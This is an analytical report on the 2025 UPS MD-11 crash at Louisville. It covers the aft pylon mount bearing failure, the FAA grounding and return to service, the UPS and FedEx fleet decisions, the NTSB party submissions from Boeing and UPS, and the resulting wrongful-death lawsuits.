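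The replacement bearing in Boeing's 2011 letter already lacked the groove, so airlines could have installed a bearing without it about 15 years earlier. FedEx described the 2026 part as newly developed, and its thicker race may be what distinguishes it from the earlier replacement.

#### Boeing's new safety argument

In 2007, Boeing decided that a broken bearing race was not dangerous because the lugs would still hold the engine. Its engineers concluded in 2026 that the pylon was safe as long as the bearing did not break, which the new inspections and replacement limit are meant to prevent.

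Boeing's analysis still used the MD-11's original certification data, which had not predicted the damage found in service, but it also included updated computer models and FedEx's maintenance history. Boeing tested the bearings under load and then checked them with a dye that seeps into surface cracks and makes them visible. Together, these provide stronger evidence than certification data alone, although the new bearing has not yet been proven over thousands of flights.

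Frequent replacement is also risky because mechanics must disturb the joint to reach the bearing, as they did before the Flight 191 crash. FedEx's machine shop practiced installing and removing the new bearing 30 times to find a method that would not damage it, and the company's Indianapolis maintenance base built a special removal tool.

#### The call for a permanent ban

Morgan McGarvey, a Democratic congressman from Kentucky, wanted the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently. In an April 24 letter, he cited the airplane's "demonstrated structural deficiencies and declining use." The new bearing addresses the known weakness in the aft mount, but not every concern about the airplane.

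The MD-11 also has a history of landing accidents, including a fatal FedEx crash in Tokyo in 2009. FedEx's vice president of airline safety said the MD-11 was now the company's best-performing airplane during landing, thanks to training. The decline in use that McGarvey described means a ban would disrupt fewer flights than it once would have, though it is not evidence that the plane is dangerous.

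After the FAA's approval in May, each MD-11 still had to stay on the ground until its operator had done the required work.

### Why UPS and FedEx made different choices

UPS announced on January 27, 2026, that it had retired its MD-11s, and recorded a charge of $137 million, or about $5.3 million per airplane. Shepardson of Reuters dates the retirement to the end of 2025. UPS therefore retired the airplanes months before the FAA approved a way to return them to service.

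The decision sped up UPS's existing plan to phase out the type. During the grounding, the airline had hired other carriers and consolidated flights to make up for the lost capacity.

Before the crash, FedEx had postponed its MD-11s' retirement from 2028 to 2032 because it needed more large freighters. The MD-11s carried about 3 million pounds of cargo a day, and each could carry more per flight than FedEx's Boeing 767s. The grounding cost FedEx up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. FreightWaves reported that the airline incurred that cost in a single quarter, which included the holiday peak.

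That is more than UPS's entire charge for retiring its fleet. The two figures are not directly comparable, because FedEx's was the cost of disrupted operations and UPS's was an accounting charge. But FedEx had a strong financial reason to repair its airplanes, and it still planned to use them for several years.

#### FedEx's repairs

The grounding left FedEx's 29 MD-11s at 16 locations, including Singapore, Tokyo, Honolulu and Anchorage. Airlines can often get a special permit to fly a grounded airplane to a repair base, but the FAA's orders prohibited such flights unless the agency specifically approved them. FedEx did not expect approval. Even a single flight would have required a takeoff, the phase of flight in which N259UP's mount broke.

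FedEx therefore planned to send six teams of technicians to the airplanes to remove the pylons and ship them to Memphis and Indianapolis, where mechanics would replace the bearings. Pilots had to take a three-day refresher course, and the airline planned test flights that included shutting down and restarting engines in the air.

Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that the first repaired airplane made a short test flight from Memphis on May 9. Commercial flights to Los Angeles and Miami followed the next day.

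By late June, four FedEx MD-11s were flying and the company had retired five, as reported by Vasile (2026), in *FedEx*. Vasile's figure of 25 more airplanes awaiting return is probably too high:

29 − 5 retired − 4 flying = 20

CAPA's *Western Global Airlines to resume operations with MD-11F aircraft* supports this count, reporting that FedEx expected to return 24 of the 29 airplanes to service. In June, FedEx said the remaining airplanes were on schedule to return before the fourth quarter of 2026, in time for the holiday season.

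#### Western Global and the DC-10s

The grounding hit Western Global hard because MD-11s made up most of its fleet. The airline furloughed pilots from November 22, and an internal memo warned of "highly invasive" inspections and a grounding of unknown length, according to Bloomberg Government's *MD-11 Grounding After Crash May Linger on ‘Invasive’ Checks* (2025).

Western Global returned one MD-11 to service in late May 2026, ch-aviation reported. After a test flight on May 21, the airplane flew from Ohio to Norfolk, Virginia, and then to the US naval station at Rota, Spain, to Sigonella, Italy, and to Djibouti. The airline's other 13 MD-11s were still inactive at the time.

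The status of the DC-10s and MD-10s is less clear. The FAA's announcement in May mentioned only the MD-11, but the older models also needed an approved inspection and repair method. The displaced race found on one DC-10 supports the FAA's decision to ground them.

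## How do UPS, Boeing and others account for the crash?

UPS says it did not require closer inspections of the bearing because Boeing had told it that a bearing failure would not endanger a flight. Boeing acknowledges that it misjudged the risk. It adds that it recommended a check for broken bearings and that airlines are responsible for maintaining their own airplanes. Both companies made these arguments in submissions the NTSB published on July 1, 2026.

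A party submission is an organization's own interpretation of the evidence. It may propose findings, a probable cause and safety recommendations, and the NTSB can accept or reject any of them. UPS, Boeing and the maintenance company ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace all faced lawsuits when the NTSB published their submissions, so each had a strong reason to emphasize others' mistakes. But the submissions deal largely with letters and manuals written many years before the crash, and readers can check the companies' claims against those documents.

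### UPS's case

UPS told the NTSB it had relied on Boeing's statements that the problem was not a safety-of-flight issue and that existing inspections were sufficient, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026). UPS also argued that Boeing's continued operational safety process had failed to identify the damage to the bearing and nearby structure as a danger to flight, Fox Business reported.

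The documents support UPS on these points. Boeing made both statements, and it did not mention the damaged lugs in either of its letters to airlines. Shannon Deckard, UPS's director of quality assurance, told the hearing, "Had we known more, we could have done more with this," according to Aviation Week.

UPS argues that it needed to do nothing more because Boeing had not changed its maintenance planning document. This argument is weaker, because Boeing had also told airlines in 2011 to check the bearing during existing inspections. UPS could have asked Boeing whether to follow the planning document or the 2011 guidance, but news reports on its submission do not mention that it did.

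UPS engineers reviewed Boeing's 2011 letter about the defect and decided that no action was necessary. UPS did not change its inspections, so the headline of Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026) fairly describes the result, but it does not show that UPS ignored the letter.

FedEx says its more frequent pylon work dates to 2008. That work also weakens UPS's case, because Boeing's assurances evidently did not stop FedEx from looking at the pylons more often than UPS did. It is not known whether Boeing's 2008 letter prompted the work or how closely FedEx's mechanics examined the bearings.

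UPS also argues that a broken race can stay in place, where a mechanic might not see it, so the check might not have prevented the crash even if UPS should have added it. UPS can argue this and still claim that it trusted the existing inspections, since it could have believed in 2011 that they would work and learned after the crash that they might not. The argument also undermines one of Boeing's reasons for its 2007 safety decision, that mechanics would find the damage by eye.

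#### Was the crash inevitable?

UPS wrote that "once the pylon separated from the aircraft, the crash was inevitable." The published evidence mostly supports this if it means that the pilots had no realistic chance of saving the airplane. They were going too fast to stop safely, nobody had told them that the engine was gone, and they had about 16 seconds before the first crashing sounds.

If UPS means that no MD-11 could fly after losing an engine and pylon, the evidence is much weaker. American Airlines Flight 191 climbed to about 325 feet above the ground after the same kind of loss, and the NTSB has not yet explained why Flight 2976 could not climb as high.

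The claim also helps UPS by moving attention away from its pilots and their training, but it does not help UPS defend its maintenance. If nothing could have saved the airplane after the separation, preventing the separation mattered even more.

### Boeing's case

Boeing told the NTSB that in 2008 it reviewed an operator's report of a failed bearing and decided, based on the information available at the time, that the failure was not a safety concern. The report was probably about the failure that a maintenance company found in September 2007. Boeing said it then recommended better inspections in a service letter and later added a procedure for detecting bearing movement to the maintenance manual.

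The part about the recommendation is accurate. The phrase "information available at the time" is harder to accept, because Boeing already knew that one broken race had left a bent lug in 2002 and that the airplane in the 2007 case had a cracked lug. Boeing's safety reviewers may not have seen the 2002 report, but the company had it. Boeing no longer has complete records, so it cannot show what the reviewers considered.

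Boeing and UPS also disagree about the maintenance planning document, which UPS treats as a required schedule and Boeing as a set of recommendations.

Both descriptions are partly true. An airline can add tasks that Boeing does not list, so UPS could have added the check even though the document had not changed. But Boeing knew that airlines rely on the document to decide what needs doing.

Boeing acknowledged error mainly at the May hearing. Boeing and FAA officials said they had not realized that a bearing failure could lead to broken lugs, Insurance Journal reported. In its submission, Boeing also listed its actions since the crash, including changes to its COS process and a redesigned bearing with a life limit of 4,000 flight cycles. This confirms the replacement limit that FedEx managers described in May.

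These changes suggest that Boeing now considers its old process inadequate. But they are weak evidence of what it should have known in 2007, since a company can learn things from an accident that it could not reasonably have known beforehand. US courts generally do not allow plaintiffs to use later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, partly because allowing it might discourage companies from making improvements.

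### The maintenance company, the FAA and the unions

Chris Hentz of ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace defended the 2021 inspections by pointing out that UPS had asked only for a corrosion check. This is a reasonable defense, since a contractor normally does the work the airline orders. It would be less convincing if a mechanic could have seen a broken race sticking out, but there is no mention of one in the maintenance records.

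Hentz also said that Boeing changed the bearing inspection to ensure that movement of the race "would be reliably detected and identified during inspection." An engineer reading this could reasonably infer that the old inspection might miss a displaced race. That makes it harder for UPS to rely on Boeing's statement, in the same letter, that the existing requirements for inspecting the mount were sufficient.

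The FAA said little in its submission beyond repeating that it was supporting the investigation. Its witnesses had been more open in May, when Melanie Violette testified that the crack in the lug never entered the COS process. Her testimony explains why the FAA did not act after 2007 better than it explains why the agency later approved the longer inspection limit, when it could have asked Boeing for the bearings' service history.

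News reports on the July documents do not describe submissions from the Teamsters, who represent UPS's mechanics, or from the Independent Pilots Association. The unions' members have different interests from UPS's managers. For example, mechanics had never heard of Boeing's 2011 letter. That helps explain what they did, but it reflects poorly on how the airline passed on information.

### What an airline should do with an advisory letter

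Service letters are not mandatory, so airlines decide for themselves which recommendations to follow. Treating every letter as urgent would leave less time for the most important problems. The manufacturer's opinion of the danger is an obvious place to start when sorting them. David Springer of UPS described this at the hearing: "We're relying on the data that's out there."

But besides the danger, an airline should consider where the part is, whether its own airplanes have had the same failure, and how much the recommended work would cost. In this case the part connected an engine to a wing, and UPS had found a broken race on one of its own airplanes.

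The check would have cost very little because mechanics were already inspecting the mount. Suppose it took an extra half hour for each of the two mounts on 27 airplanes:

27 × 2 × 0.5 = 27 hours of work every six years

The half-hour figure is invented, but even several times that would be little work for an airline of UPS's size. Replacing all the old bearings would have been a much larger job, and UPS had a better case for delaying it.

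An inexpensive check can be worth doing even when the manufacturer thinks the danger is low, because the manufacturer might be wrong. UPS also had a chance to reconsider its decision after Boeing's second letter, which described four failures instead of one, but it reached the same conclusion as before.

### What a manufacturer owes airlines

Boeing told airlines in its letters that broken bearings were harmless, but did not mention the bent and cracked lugs, the facts most likely to make airline engineers doubt that conclusion. Only Boeing knew about all four cases of lug damage, so nobody else could use the same evidence to correct its mistake.

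Boeing might reply that its engineers sincerely believed one lug would hold if the other failed, and that a letter to airlines cannot include every detail of every repair. Minor observations can hide important ones in a long letter. But a crack in a part that holds an engine to the wing is important, and Boeing could have mentioned it in a sentence or two.

Many US states also require manufacturers to warn customers about dangers they discover after selling a product. Courts commonly ask whether the manufacturer knew or should have known of a serious risk, whether it could identify and reach the users, and whether the risk justified the effort of a warning. Boeing was already writing to MD-11 operators about this part, so a warning would have taken little effort. The main dispute would be whether Boeing should have recognized the risk.

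In Carrier Management (2026), former federal crash investigator Alan Diehl said the NTSB would have to decide whether Boeing's service letter on replacement bearings, which still allowed airlines to install the old bearing, was "an adequate solution to a known problem." The article incorrectly calls the letter a service bulletin.

### The view that all four share responsibility

Former investigator Jeff Guzzetti told the Associated Press in July that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company all contributed to the accident "to some degree."

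In January, Guzzetti had already said that the 2011 letter raised questions about both Boeing and UPS, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

His view fits the documents better than any account that blames a single organization. Boeing misjudged the danger and left out the lug damage, the FAA accepted Boeing's analysis, and UPS did not add an inexpensive check Boeing had recommended. The case against the maintenance company is the weakest of the four, because it appears to have done the inspections UPS ordered.

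But the four did not have equal influence. UPS and the FAA both based their decisions on Boeing's judgment, so an accurate warning from Boeing could have changed what both did, whereas a better inspection program at UPS would have protected only UPS's airplanes.

Guzzetti said the NTSB's task was now to "apportion that responsibility." The board can name a probable cause and contributing factors, as it did after Flight 191, but it does not give each organization a percentage of the blame. UPS pointed out in May that the questions and comments at the hearing "do not reflect the NTSB's findings or conclusions," Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

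### The lawsuits

The first lawsuit, filed in federal court in November 2025, accused UPS of negligence and wanton conduct, according to Fortune (2025). On December 3, the families of Angela Anderson, 45, and Trinadette Chavez, 37, who were both killed on the ground, sued in Jefferson Circuit Court, the state trial court in Louisville. Anderson had been shopping at a business near the airport, and Chavez worked at Grade A Auto Parts.

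The two families sued UPS, Boeing, General Electric and the maintenance company, named in the lawsuits as VT San Antonio Aerospace. The families allege that the companies knew or should have known the airplane was unsafe, and that the maintenance company failed to inspect it adequately, according to Bloomberg Law's *UPS Hit With Wrongful Death Suits Over Kentucky Cargo Jet Crash* (2025). The published evidence gives little support to the claim against General Electric, because its engines ran normally until the separation and it did not make the part that broke.

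The widow of Dana Diamond, the relief officer, sued Boeing, General Electric and the maintenance company, according to FLYING's *Widow of Pilot Killed in UPS Crash Sues Boeing, GE*. UPS is not among the listed defendants, probably because workers' compensation laws usually prevent an employee's family from suing the employer for negligence. ArcaMax reported that the lawsuit alleges the maintenance company failed "to detect an unsafe condition" during the airplane's six-week visit. No inspection of the aft mount was due then, so this claim may depend on what mechanics should have noticed while doing other work.

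The largest group of cases came in May 2026, when more than 100 survivors, relatives and business owners filed 15 lawsuits. FLYING's *New Lawsuits Target UPS, Boeing, Late Pilot’s Estate Over Fatal Louisville Crash* reported that they accused the companies of negligence and of failing to deal with known defects in the pylon. The defendants also included the insurer Allianz and the estate of Captain Richard Wartenberg, Good Morning America reported. Local news outlets reported on October 21 that the estate was no longer a defendant in those lawsuits. In July, the family of another victim, Matthew Sweets, had sued UPS, Boeing, General Electric and the maintenance company, WDRB reported.

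UPS tried to move at least one wrongful-death case to federal court. Federal courts can hear many state-law disputes between parties from different states, and a company counts as belonging to the state where it has its principal place of business. US District Judge David Hale ruled in July that UPS had "failed to show that its principal place of business is not Kentucky," according to WDRB's *Federal judge rules wrongful death lawsuit tied to Louisville UPS crash belongs*. He sent the case, which concerns the death of a Jefferson County woman, back to state court, as Kelley (2026) also reported in *Wrongful death lawsuit against UPS to be heard in Kentucky court*.

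In August, an insurer joined the lawsuit over Chavez's death to recover benefits it had paid to her family, according to WDRB's *Insurer joins Louisville UPS crash lawsuit to recover benefits paid*. Insurers can often seek repayment from whoever is legally responsible for a death. On October 19, more than 20 lawyers met in court to discuss a consolidated case.

### Why the NTSB's findings do not decide the lawsuits

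The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones, and it can criticize a company's decision without considering whether the company broke a legal duty. A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove that the defendant had such a duty, breached it and thereby caused the harm. A jury could therefore reject a claim against a company the NTSB criticizes, or accept one against a company the NTSB does not mention.

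Kentucky juries also divide fault by percentage, which the NTSB does not do. If a jury awarded a family $10 million and assigned a company 30 percent of the fault, that company would generally owe $3 million. Each defendant can therefore save money by showing that another was more to blame, which is a good reason to read the companies' submissions cautiously.

Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the US Code bars NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so lawyers in these trials cannot use the board's conclusion about why the lugs broke. The NTSB's regulations make an exception for its investigators' factual reports, which contain no analysis or finding of probable cause, so lawyers may be able to show a jury the laboratory's findings on the broken lugs.
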